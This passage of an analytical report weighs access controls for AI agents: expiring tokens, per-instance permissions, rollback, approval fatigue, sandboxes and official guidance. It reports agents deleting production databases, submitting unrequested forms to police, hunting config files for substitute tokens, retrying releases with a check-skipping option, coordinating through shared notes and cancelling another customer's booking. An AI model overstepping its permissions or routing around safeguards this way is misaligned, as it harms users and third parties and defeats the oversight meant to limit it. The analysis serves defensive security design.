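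The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and the department called the delay unacceptable. The only possible rollback was a compensating action, telling the police to disregard the tip, which would have been much more useful in July. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

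Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. It also tested its new blocking measures on the reported cases, and they stopped every one. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is only weak evidence that the measures would stop behaviour it hasn't seen yet.

Permissions can also fail to separate one instance from another. Mediafax describes another OpenAI disclosure, in which models in training used an internal system called Artifactory to leave notes for other runs. Agents read one another's notes and used them to improve their answers. Giving each run its own identity would have shown which run wrote each note. Preventing the exchange would also have required separate permissions, so that no run could read what another had stored.

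### The incidents against the controls

The entries below are inferences, except that restored copies did bring back the data in the two deletion cases. "Limited" means the control would have reduced the harm but not prevented it.

| Incident | Expiry | Permissions for each instance | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Drift tokens, August 2025 | Limited: perhaps little effect on the export, but many credentials in the stolen records would have expired | Limited, if the thief couldn't issue new tokens; a ceiling on each connection would be more dependable | Not affected |
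| Replit's deletion of a database, July 2025 | Not affected, unless access had ended when the freeze began | Prevented, by allowing access only to the development database | Limited: Lemkin got the data back |
| PocketOS's database and backups, April 2026 | Probably prevented, unless the token was new | Prevented, if the agent could reach no broader credential | Limited: copies at another site survived, but the outage lasted 30 hours |
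| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | Not affected, if the agent used no credential | Possibly prevented, by limits on OpenAI's side | Not affected for files the agent read; limited for any it wrote |
| Claude's access to paid data, reported October 2026 | Not affected | Prevented, by narrower tokens from the websites | Not affected |
| Claude's form submissions, reported October 2026 | Not affected | Prevented, by refusing submissions to outside websites | Limited, if the recipient hears in time |

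Permissions look like the most effective of the three controls, partly because it is easy to write the rule that would have stopped an agent from deleting a database after it has done so. Lemkin and Crane would have needed that rule beforehand, along with rules for many accidents that never happened. Expiry and rollback depend less on predicting the specific accident, so the conclusions about them are probably more reliable.

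### What publicised cases leave out

The table omits incidents that a control stopped, such as the theft of a token that had already expired or the loss of a database that was restored within a minute. Such incidents are rarely reported. Most cases that reach the news are ones where the controls were missing or failed, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often each control works.

Most incidents don't become public either. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by the two companies' models. Some came from tests in which researchers tried to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. A sample of five is very weak evidence about a group that large and varied.

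No one can calculate a failure rate from these reports either. OpenAI warns that its published cases don't measure how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's search for an earlier and more serious set of incidents shows that any rate would depend heavily on which transcripts were searched. In July 2026 it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or one case per 47,000. That search missed some transcripts with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same three cases and a fourth that had turned up in August, or one case per 120 million. BTW Media points out that even the first figure isn't a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, task and configuration.

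The facts also come largely from people with something at stake. Crane had lost his company's data and blamed his suppliers. Masad was defending a product, and OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting on their own models. In the Medicare case, the government said the agent wrote files to a server, but OpenAI's published account didn't confirm it.

These cases can't show whether agents are more dangerous than staff or human attackers, because there is no comparable set of incidents involving people with the same access. The amount of publicity an incident gets is a poor guide to the relative danger. Cyprus Mail printed its article on the Medicare portal beside a list of earlier Australian breaches. In 2022, an intruder used one stolen user credential to expose the contact details of about 2.2 million customers of the retailer MyDeal, and another breach exposed the data of about 9.7 million current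 and former customers of the health insurer Medibank.

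## What checks cost people and what they cost agents

Much of the case for stricter checks on agents depends on the idea that agents don't mind them. Dan Smith makes this argument in a reply to a LessWrong post, *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. Smith writes that a person would quit if they had to repeat one step of a workflow 1,000 times and ask for permission each time, while an AI system can request specific database rows and fields for each task with very little slowdown. Smith argues that companies don't need to give agents the same broad access as employees, because they designed their workflows partly to keep employees happy.

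Smith gives no measurements, but other researchers have studied how much checking people tolerate, and some figures now exist for agents. Both relate to friction, security engineers' term for the time, attention and work lost by whoever must pass a check.

### How much checking people tolerate

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The decision depended heavily on the burdens and benefits the employees expected from complying. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which they comply less. An employer therefore has a limited amount of goodwill to draw on, and a pointless rule leaves less of it for important ones.

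Seventeen interviews can show how employees think about these rules, but not how many checks they will tolerate. A larger set of interviews produced similar findings. *Comply or die is dead* analyses the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking security policies, and identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

Forced password changes show what can happen when people put minimal effort into following a tiresome rule. The University of North Carolina required staff and students to change their passwords every three months. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether this locked out a thief who already knew an old password. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts and recovered 31,075 of the passwords. Their program then made common small edits to an old password, such as increasing a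 number at the end, to see whether it could reach a later password for the same account.

With unlimited guesses, it succeeded for 41% of the 7,752 accounts in the test, in under three seconds each on average. For 17% of accounts it needed fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a live sign-in page. If the owner had made such edits before, the success rate with unlimited guesses rose to 63%.

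The sample leans towards guessable passwords, because Zhang and colleagues could use only accounts for which they had recovered at least one password. But even if the program had failed on every account they left out, it would have succeeded on about 31% of all the accounts. The university asked everybody to change passwords four times a year, yet for a large share of accounts a thief could have worked out the new password from the old one.

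Approving a sign-in on a phone is much less work than inventing a password. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analysed nine months of sign-in records from the University of California, Irvine, covering 2,559 people, nearly all of them students. After entering a password, each had to press "approve" in an app called Duo. This took 9.29 seconds on average, or 7.82 seconds without the slowest 5% of cases. About 4.35% of sign-ins failed because the person didn't complete the approval. Of 57 users surveyed, most found the task easy but annoying, although most used Duo only once or twice a day.

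People object more to the number of checks than to being checked. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 95% of participants expected services to notify them of logins, but over 90% didn't want a notification every time.

### Approving somebody else's sign-in

Attackers exploit this annoyance with the repeated sign-in requests that NIST's guidelines describe. An attacker with a user's password can trigger hundreds of them in a short time, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*.

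Estimates of how often people approve a false prompt vary widely. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that Microsoft's studies found about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try, but doesn't describe how the studies were done. At that rate, sending one prompt to each person in a company of 5,000 would produce about 50 acceptances.

Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications*, got a far higher figure when they sent a false prompt at about the same time as the real one. Participants signing in to an account in the laboratory accepted the false prompt 68% of the time, and about 99% of the time when it showed their own location and computer details.

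Jubur and colleagues checked whether participants were approving prompts without looking, and found that they often responded with some care but couldn't tell the two prompts apart. Some apparent carelessness may therefore be due to prompts that don't contain enough information for anyone to know to refuse them. Microsoft's remedy was to show the location and the application, and to make people type a two-digit number from the sign-in screen. Weinert reports that this eliminated these attacks in Microsoft's studies, though it also takes the user more effort each time.

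### Why staff keep standing access

Just-in-time access would put this kind of friction into the working day. Suppose Dana opens the table of suppliers' bank details 20 times a day. If she has to request access each time and her manager takes five minutes to answer, she spends 100 minutes a day waiting. The manager has to stop work 20 times, and probably knows less than Dana about whether she needs the table. After a week, the manager will approve every request or give her access for the whole year.

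A technician who is called at three in the morning about a failed server can't wait for someone to wake up and approve a request, so the company needs a way to bypass the approval process in emergencies. Staff in a hurry will be tempted to use it for ordinary work too.

Few companies seem to have overcome these problems. CyberArk, which sells access controls, surveyed 500 US professionals, SC Media reports. Only 1% of organisations had fully adopted just-in-time access for administrators and others with powerful accounts, and 91% kept at least half of such access always on. According to CyberArk, 66% of respondents said that traditional reviews of this access delayed projects, and 63% admitted that employees bypass controls to work faster. CyberArk benefits if companies look behind, but the respondents had little reason to exaggerate their colleagues' rule-breaking.

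Software could approve Dana's routine requests immediately and remove most of the waiting. But someone would first have to define what counts as routine, which is hard when the job changes with every phone call. Permissions are often easier to define for an agent because the company starts it for a particular task. A broker can work them out from the task's template before the agent makes its first request. This advantage largely disappears if the agent's task is as open-ended as Dana's job.

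### Delays and wrong refusals

An agent's permission checks take almost no time when software decides by a fixed rule. Those that Hagverdiyev and others measured took from a fraction of a millisecond to about 24 milliseconds, so Smith is right about the delay in such cases.

Fixed rules can't settle every request, though. If a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code project, no simple rule can determine whether the user also meant the copies on the company's shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a second AI model to review the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in such cases. Reading a file or editing one inside the project needs no review. For most other actions, the second model first makes a quick decision to allow or block, and it reasons at greater length only if that decision is to block.

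Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday work. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the longer reasoning reduced this to 0.4%. But of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the complete system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. Anthropic doesn't give the delay in seconds.

A 0.4% rate of wrong refusals matters more in long tasks than in short ones. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 250 checked requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.996^250), and one that makes 1,000 will get about four on average. After a refusal, Claude Code looks for a safer method, so a single mistake usually leads to only one more attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running unattended, the software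 ends the run.

If errors were independent, an agent would need about 5,000 requests to get 20 wrong refusals, and three in a row would almost never happen. But the errors are likely to come in clusters. By default, the reviewer treats only the code project the agent is working in as trusted, so the company's own cloud storage counts as external until somebody adds it to the settings. An overnight job that saves its results there could get the same refusal several times and be stopped before it finishes.

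Strict limits can also make an agent fail at a task without stopping it, so work is lost even if no employee has to wait. In Suresh and Gao's tests, for instance, AgentCap reduced GPT-5.4's success rate by 7.2 percentage points on tasks that involved no attack.

### When the agent tries another route

Some agents look for a way around an obstacle, as several did in the website incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Smith's argument assumes instead that an agent asks, gets an answer and carries on.

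In one example from the work of Anthropic's own staff, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work. In another, an agent tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a third case, in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked that attempt.

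Some of these obstacles were ordinary faults rather than security controls, but an expired token or a missing permission can produce a similar error message. More checks therefore create more occasions when an agent may look for another credential. If a company shortens its tokens' lifetime from an hour to five minutes, the surrounding software should renew them so that the model never encounters an expired one.

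Staff who bypass controls are usually in a hurry, or annoyed. Agents can do something similar without being either.

### Consent fatigue

The simplest way to handle an agent that may misjudge its limits is to have a person approve its actions. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST warn that relying too heavily on approval leads to consent fatigue. Agents often need a new tool or data source partway through their work, and each request interrupts somebody. If the requests come too often, people learn to click "allow" just to keep the agent going. The company then has a record of an employee authorising an action they never really considered, which could be worse for a later investigation than having no record.

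Anthropic's published figures fit this description. Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts according to its earlier article, and 97% by August 2026. The rate alone doesn't prove much, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless.

Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on code in a test environment. Once in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

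The testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer let through. An extra approval from someone like these testers would have added very little protection.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue, but testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, so fatigue may not explain all of it.

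Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts, and its test may have made people look less careful than they are. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake wouldn't have harmed them. A developer who might lose their own customer database would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a tired developer at the end of the week.

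Anthropic also examined real sessions its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. An AI model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work.

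Even so, Anthropic doesn't recommend the reviewer as a replacement for careful human checks on important systems. It concedes in its earlier article that switching to the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually examines every action.

People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code can present a plan for the whole task before it begins, and users reject 39% of these plans. Many rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just prefer a different design, but they show that people read the plans. Fisher and Galluzzo mention a similar idea, in which a user approves a "flight plan" for an agent's actions. One approval covers many steps, and software can check that each step stays within the plan.

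### Sandboxes and set-up work

A company can also reduce approval prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can change only certain files and connect only to certain network addresses. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code can run commands inside its sandbox without asking, and the user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to reach something outside. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut approval prompts by 84%.

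The sandbox needs to limit both file access and internet access. If an agent can read secret keys and use the whole internet, hidden instructions could make it send the keys to an attacker. If it has no internet access but can change any file, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox.

People have to set these limits, so much of the friction that the agent is spared falls on them instead. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring. If an agent needs a new software library, its developer may have to ask an administrator to allow another website, and the agent can't finish until the administrator responds. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at the software company Gusto, work involving several code projects used to stall while the agent waited for access to folders. Since Gusto introduced the AI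 reviewer, about 10% of sessions have included a refusal. The agent can resolve many of these itself, but at that rate a company with 1,000 sessions a day would have about 100 with a refusal that somebody might ask its support staff to explain.

Developers who tire of the prompts can switch many of them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Five per cent allowed every command. Another 43% allowed all programs in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether.

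This is much the same behaviour that Beautement and colleagues found among office staff, except that the check applies to the agent and the user is the one who loses patience. Anthropic's AI reviewer suspends the broadest of these rules while it is active. A company could go further and stop users from turning the checks off, but unless it also makes the checks faster, developers may switch to a tool that the company doesn't control.

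### Lending an agent a login

An employee can skip the process of getting separate credentials for an agent by letting it use theirs. Suppose Dana wants an agent to sort her supplier emails. The official procedure requires a form, a security review and a two-week wait. She could instead let the agent use her account and have it working that morning.

The agent would then have Dana's access to the payment system as well as her mailbox, and the log would list its actions as hers. If it sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the company might well investigate Dana first. The strict, slow official route would have left the company with less control than if it had offered her a simple agent account with moderate limits.

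Fisher and Galluzzo treat this as a problem of convenience as much as of security. They argue that credential lending will continue to spread in consumer services unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". Companies have more control over their staff than a shop has over its customers, but they face a similar problem when an agent runs on an employee's own computer under the employee's account, which developers often like because it is convenient.

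Agents can also ask for a login. In the Model Context Protocol, a feature called elicitation lets a tool ask the user for information during a task. This helps when the agent needs to know which of two suppliers Dana meant. But a tool could use the same feature to ask for her password, and someone who has already answered 30 harmless questions that morning may type it in. The protocol includes a warning to developers not to use the feature for sensitive information.

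Credential lending is hard to detect afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Shared keys and poor logs cause the same confusion, so the figure doesn't show how many of these organisations have employees who lend credentials. But a company that can't tell the two apart would have trouble finding out whether its strict rules for agents apply to most of its agents or only to the registered ones.

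A broker that issues an agent's identity automatically when the agent starts would remove most of the temptation to lend agents a password. Dana would press one button and get an agent that can read her supplier emails and nothing else, which would take less effort than lending it her password.

### A thousand requests

The costs are easier to compare with Smith's example of 1,000 identical steps, each of which needs permission. The table uses these assumptions:

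- An expected prompt takes a person eight seconds to approve, roughly what Prapty and Tsudik measured.
- Reading a command properly and thinking about it takes 30 seconds.
- A fixed rule takes 0.02 seconds, and an AI reviewer takes one second.
- The AI reviewer wrongly refuses four of the 1,000 requests, and a person spends two minutes sorting out each one.

| Who does the work and who checks it | Delay to the work | People's time |
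|---|---|---|
| Employee, who approves each step on a phone | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Agent, with a fixed rule | 20 seconds | None after set-up |
| Agent, with an AI reviewer | 17 minutes, or 25 if it waits for help with the wrong refusals | 8 minutes |
| Agent, with a person who clicks quickly | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Agent, with a person who reads each request | 8 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

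Smith's claim holds when software checks an agent's requests, but not when a person does, because that person has to click as often as the employee would have. Reading every request properly would take more than a full working day, so the supervisor would have the job that Smith says would make an employee quit. The table also assumes that the supervisor never leaves the desk. If they take an hour for lunch, the agent waits an hour. With ten such agents running at once, the company would need more than ten full-time supervisors.

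If a sandbox removed 84% of the requests, reading the remaining 160 would take 80 minutes. The company could reduce that time further by asking a person to approve only actions that would be hard to undo, but this depends on classifying actions well. Waghmare and Sufi's rules, for example, would still have produced 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs.

If ten of the 1,000 requests were dangerous, then at the rates in Anthropic's experiment a person would catch one or two of them and the AI reviewer about nine. Someone who spent the full 30 seconds on each request would presumably do better than the testers, but they would have to keep it up for eight hours.

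The table leaves out the time it takes to write the rules. If an engineer spends 40 hours on them and each automatic check replaces a 30-second review by a person, the company recovers that time after 4,800 requests. An agent that makes 1,000 requests a day reaches that number within a working week. An employee who needs a colleague's approval 20 times a day would take 240 working days, or about a year. The same rules would spare both of them the wait, but the company recovers the time much sooner with the agent because it makes so many requests of the same kind. For an unusual task that an agent performs twice a year, the company may never recover the time, and having a person read each request would take less work.

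## How much access an agent should start with

Smith's claim that agents don't mind checks was part of a wider argument about the security baseline for agents, the minimum controls that every agent must have. A company deploying its first agent can trust it like an employee, restrict it like a customer, or write new rules.

### Insiders and outsiders

Smith was replying to Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to control AI systems. Shlegeris's *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025) contrasts how companies guard against outsiders and insiders.

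AWS's customers are outsiders. A customer can run any code on a rented machine and still can't open another customer's private files. Software enforces this limit, so it holds even if no employee is watching. Fixed limits suit AWS's customers because the company has a great many customers and each needs only a few kinds of access.

AWS's engineers are insiders who could misuse administrator rights or hide harmful code in an update. Limits tight enough to rule this out would also stop them from working, so companies rely on colleagues to review code and jointly approve sensitive commands. This takes people's time, but there are far fewer engineers than customers to check. Engineers also get few chances to test the defences, because a company can fire those it catches or have them arrested.

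Shlegeris accepts that companies mix these methods. Security staff investigate odd behaviour by customers, and engineers do much of their work through commands the company already knows are safe.

Shlegeris reports that security staff at AI companies often picture agents as outsiders, confined to a small, locked-down set of systems. He expects agents that do engineering work to need insiders' access instead. They would also be as numerous as outsiders, so they would outnumber the people checking them. He says he isn't sure how much access they will need, and many of the replies are about this.

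### A fault with no known cause

Suppose one in ten payments on a company's web shop starts failing. The cause might be a recent software release, an expired certificate, a full disk or a change at the payment provider. An engineer would look into all four. If the company gives the job to an agent, nobody can list the permissions it needs beforehand, because they depend on a cause that is still unknown.

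A commenter replying to Shlegeris guesses that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of an agent from no more than 20% of the access, but gives no data. Noyan's predicted permissions came close, covering 79% of tasks with 16% of the risk-weighted access. However, those were office tasks with a written description, and the payment fault would more likely be among the 21% of tasks not covered.

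Finding a fault mostly involves reading, and the repair usually changes one thing. The agent could therefore start with permission to read logs, settings and release history across many systems, but not to change them. If it finds that a release set the limit on database connections too low, it can request permission to change that one setting for ten minutes.

Reading also carries risks. Logs can contain customers' details and working tokens, and a stranger can get text into an error log by typing it into a form. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, all together. The agent reading the logs already has the first two,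 so the company should block its outside connections. The agent then can't check the payment company's status page, so someone else has to.

An agent with read-only access won't find every fault. It may need to restart a service, or go back to the previous release, to see whether payments recover. The company can allow a few such changes in advance if they are easy to undo.

Shlegeris is right that a short, fixed list of permissions wouldn't work for this job. But at the start the agent only needs broad access to read the company's systems, which is much less dangerous than broad access to change them.

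### Splitting the work between agents

Companies could also divide the job among several agents. One commenter describes a plan in which some agents write and test code in an isolated copy, others review and approve the code, and a third group guards sensitive data. The commenter doubts that companies will do this, because a single agent doing the whole job would be cheaper, easier to build and probably better at it.

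Another commenter answers that companies face the same temptation with people. Developers would deliver features faster if they had full control of the live servers and the database, yet most software companies don't give it to them. The work on the payment fault could be divided so that one agent finds the cause, another prepares the repair and a third releases it. The handovers would take some time, but probably less than between three people who all have other work.

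Other commenters object that separate roles work for staff partly because people want different things, so an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a way to cheat their employer. Copies of one model are a weaker check on each other, but the limits on their permissions still apply. An agent that can only read logs can't delete the order database, even if the reviewing agent approves the deletion.

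According to a later reply, agents need separate roles even more than people do. A company can fire one of its 100 developers for repeatedly releasing insecure code and lose only 1% of its team, but if the same thing happens with 100 instances of one model, any remedy affects all 100. This seems persuasive, because if only a few instances can release code, the company can suspend those and keep the rest working while it investigates.

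One commenter suspects that much valuable work requires an agent with a long, continuous memory, which would make short-lived instances far less useful. For example, an engineer might remember that payments failed in the same way last March, but a new instance would not. The company can store notes on past faults and show them to each new instance, so a long memory doesn't require a long-lived credential, although it is less clear whether notes can replace experience.

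### What competition rewards

A numerical example helps in judging the prediction that companies will choose broad access. Suppose a company loses £200 for every minute that payments fail. An agent with full access repairs the fault in ten minutes. An agent with limited access has to ask a person twice and waits five minutes each time, so the fault lasts ten minutes longer and costs the company another £2,000.

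Suppose also that a serious mistake, such as deleting the order database, would cost £500,000. Full access is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 250 chance of such a mistake to each repair (£2,000 ÷ £500,000 = 0.4%).

A company is unlikely to know that chance so precisely. The savings are easy to see, and with 50 faults a year they come to £100,000. If the real chance were one in 125, full access would on average cost twice as much as it saved, but the company would still have a 45% chance of having no accident in its first two years (0.992^100). After two years without one, its managers might well think the limits were a waste of money, and so might competitors who had seen the savings.

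A possible remedy is to have software answer the requests. If it answers each one in ten seconds, by the same calculation the limits cost only £67 per fault, and full access is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 7,500 chance of a serious mistake. Companies seem more likely to keep limits that cost so little. But the software can only answer that quickly if somebody has already decided which settings an agent may change and by how much.

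### The same rules for everyone

A company could treat an agent like an employee in the same role. Andrew Tannenbaum, a cybersecurity lawyer, similarly says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that safeguards for agents should include the same basic practices as for business systems generally. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, issued by six agencies, also advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. The company already has roles, logs and people who know how to run them. Employees also have less reason to lend an agent their login if it can get the same access officially.

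The main objection is that an employee's access is usually broader than any one task requires. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of a government purchasing specialist who can open several document stores. An agent that summarises documents in one store needs to read only that store. The unneeded access is more dangerous with an agent because it works faster than an employee and isn't deterred by the threat of dismissal.

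The company could instead make the rules equal by tightening them for staff. A good reason is that an intruder who steals an engineer's login gets all the engineer's standing access. With help from AI, as in the case Sysdig observed, the intruder can use that access about as fast as an agent would.

Staff would find expiring permissions far more disruptive than expiring credentials. An engineer can sign in once in the morning while their computer fetches a new token every hour in the background, but if permissions expire after each task, the engineer has to request them again for the next one. According to *Identity as a lifecycle, not a setting*, a blog post by the software company DataRobot, this disruption is partly why just-in-time access for people keeps stalling.

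Short-lived tokens for everyone therefore seem like an easy improvement. The company could require staff to get just-in-time permission only for dangerous actions they rarely perform. For example, an engineer who deletes a live database twice a year can wait five minutes for approval each time.

### Stricter rules for agents

DataRobot recommends just-in-time access for every agent, with no access between tasks. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) suggests a milder version, in which a company scrutinizes an agent as closely as it would a highly privileged employee before approving it. The company should then be able to withdraw the agent's permissions immediately, rather than waiting for a quarterly review.

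Agents' speed, their numbers and the risk of prompt injection are strong reasons to treat them differently from staff. Extra checks are also less burdensome for agents than for staff, at least when software carries them out.

But stricter rules for agents work only if the company can tell which actors are agents, and most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey couldn't do so clearly. Strict rules also encourage employees to lend agents their logins. And if an engineer pastes an agent's command into a live server without reading it, the looser rules for people apply, though the danger is much the same as if the agent had run it.

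The tools for limiting access may not be ready either. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in, told NIST that agents need detailed permission decisions from access systems that are still maturing. A company could adopt a strict policy and then find that an older system allows only full access or none.

### Rules based on possible harm

A third policy bases its rules on what an action could damage, regardless of who performs it. Anyone may restart the payment service, and anyone may change the database limit if the system has saved the old value. Deleting the order database needs a second person's approval, even if a senior engineer asks for it.

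The AWS and SANS specialists propose something close to this for agents. Help Net Security reports that they want software to assess each tool call by what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. High-impact actions would go to a person, however confident the system is, while low-impact actions would run unattended if confidence is high.

This policy doesn't depend on distinguishing agents from people. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data used a token meant for managing web domains, so a rule about who may delete a database might have failed if the system had accepted the token. Requiring a person's approval for every such deletion would have stopped the agent.

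Rules of this kind can also restrict agents more than people, even if they don't mention agents. Suppose an employee issues ten £80 refunds an hour and an agent issues ten a minute. If both start paying the wrong customers and nobody notices for four hours, the employee loses the company £3,200 and the agent loses it £192,000. If the payment system limits each account to sending £1,000 an hour, the employee never reaches the limit, and the agent loses at most £4,000.

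Harm is hard to rate, as Sufi's many corrections to the draft labels for agents' tools showed. Even a task that a company would probably rate as harmless, such as booking a gym class, can harm somebody. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant whose user had asked it to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

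Risk also depends on how likely harm is. The six agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by likelihood as well as by impact and reversibility, and the likelihood of a mistake depends partly on who is acting. An engineer with ten years' experience and an agent that has just read a stranger's email may request the same change, and it makes sense to consider that difference when assessing the risk.

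Even so, rules based on harm look like the best starting point, because they still apply when an agent uses the wrong credential or an employee's login. The company can then add a few agent-specific rules where the difference between agents and staff matters most. For example, it could end an instance's permissions when the task ends and bar another copy of the same model from acting as the second approver.

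### What official guidance covers

Official guidance on agents mostly combines stricter rules for agents with limits that depend on harm. It is also voluntary.

NIST has moved from asking questions to setting out principles during 2026. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for advice and set no rules. They initially limited the project to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They asked how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether permissions can change when an agent gets new tools, but not about rollback. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts over 600 formal responses.

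*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. Organisations should apply the principles according to the risk posed by the agent's actions and the data it can reach. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

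A detailed practice guide is still to come. NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis through the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI). In September, NIST (2026) separately issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

CISA and its partner agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically about agents. The agencies recommend that organisations give an agent limited access at first and widen it in stages as they learn how the agent behaves. Besides credentials that expire when the job ends, they recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and a new cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged request.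 The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out using an agent on the payment fault. But the same agencies give detailed rules for high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring approval from several agents, which is weak protection if the agents are copies of one model.

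The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. Under these principles, an agent's credentials should permit only listed actions and last for a limited time, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. An agent that needs a helper would therefore have to get the helper a new credential, whereas AgentCap lets an agent hand over a narrower token itself.

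The contributors also want an agent's permissions to match its current task and change as the task develops, with explicit authorisation for any increase. This suits the payment fault better than Cloudflare's design, in which permissions can only shrink during a task, because the agent could start with read-only access and later gain permission to change the faulty setting.

| Text | Status | Expiry | Separate identity and permissions | Rollback |
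|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, February 2026 | Draft that asks questions | Asks whether identity details should last only as long as a task | Asks how to identify agents and limit their access | Omitted |
| NIST's ten principles, October 2026, as summarised by Biometric Update | Voluntary | Temporary, revocable access | An identity for each agent, with minimal access | Not mentioned |
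| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, May 2026 | Voluntary | Credentials that end with the job | Keys for each agent, but unclear for each copy | Covers the agent's behaviour, and reversing finished tasks in general terms |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Expert agreement, not policy | Time-limited credentials | Unique identifiers, and permissions for the current task | Not one of the ten principles, though the ability to interrupt an agent is |

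Rollback gets the least attention in these texts. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government agencies, more directly than most, to have a way to stop an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state. This too is best-practice guidance. None of these texts explains how to recover a payment or correct 5,000 records that other people have since edited.

Binding duties come mainly from more general rules. For US agencies, NIST's catalogue of controls already applies least privilege to software. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, which would help trace an agent's actions, but that duty doesn't apply yet. A private company can ignore the voluntary guidance unless a customer, insurer or regulator requires compliance, for instance through a contract that requires short-lived credentials.
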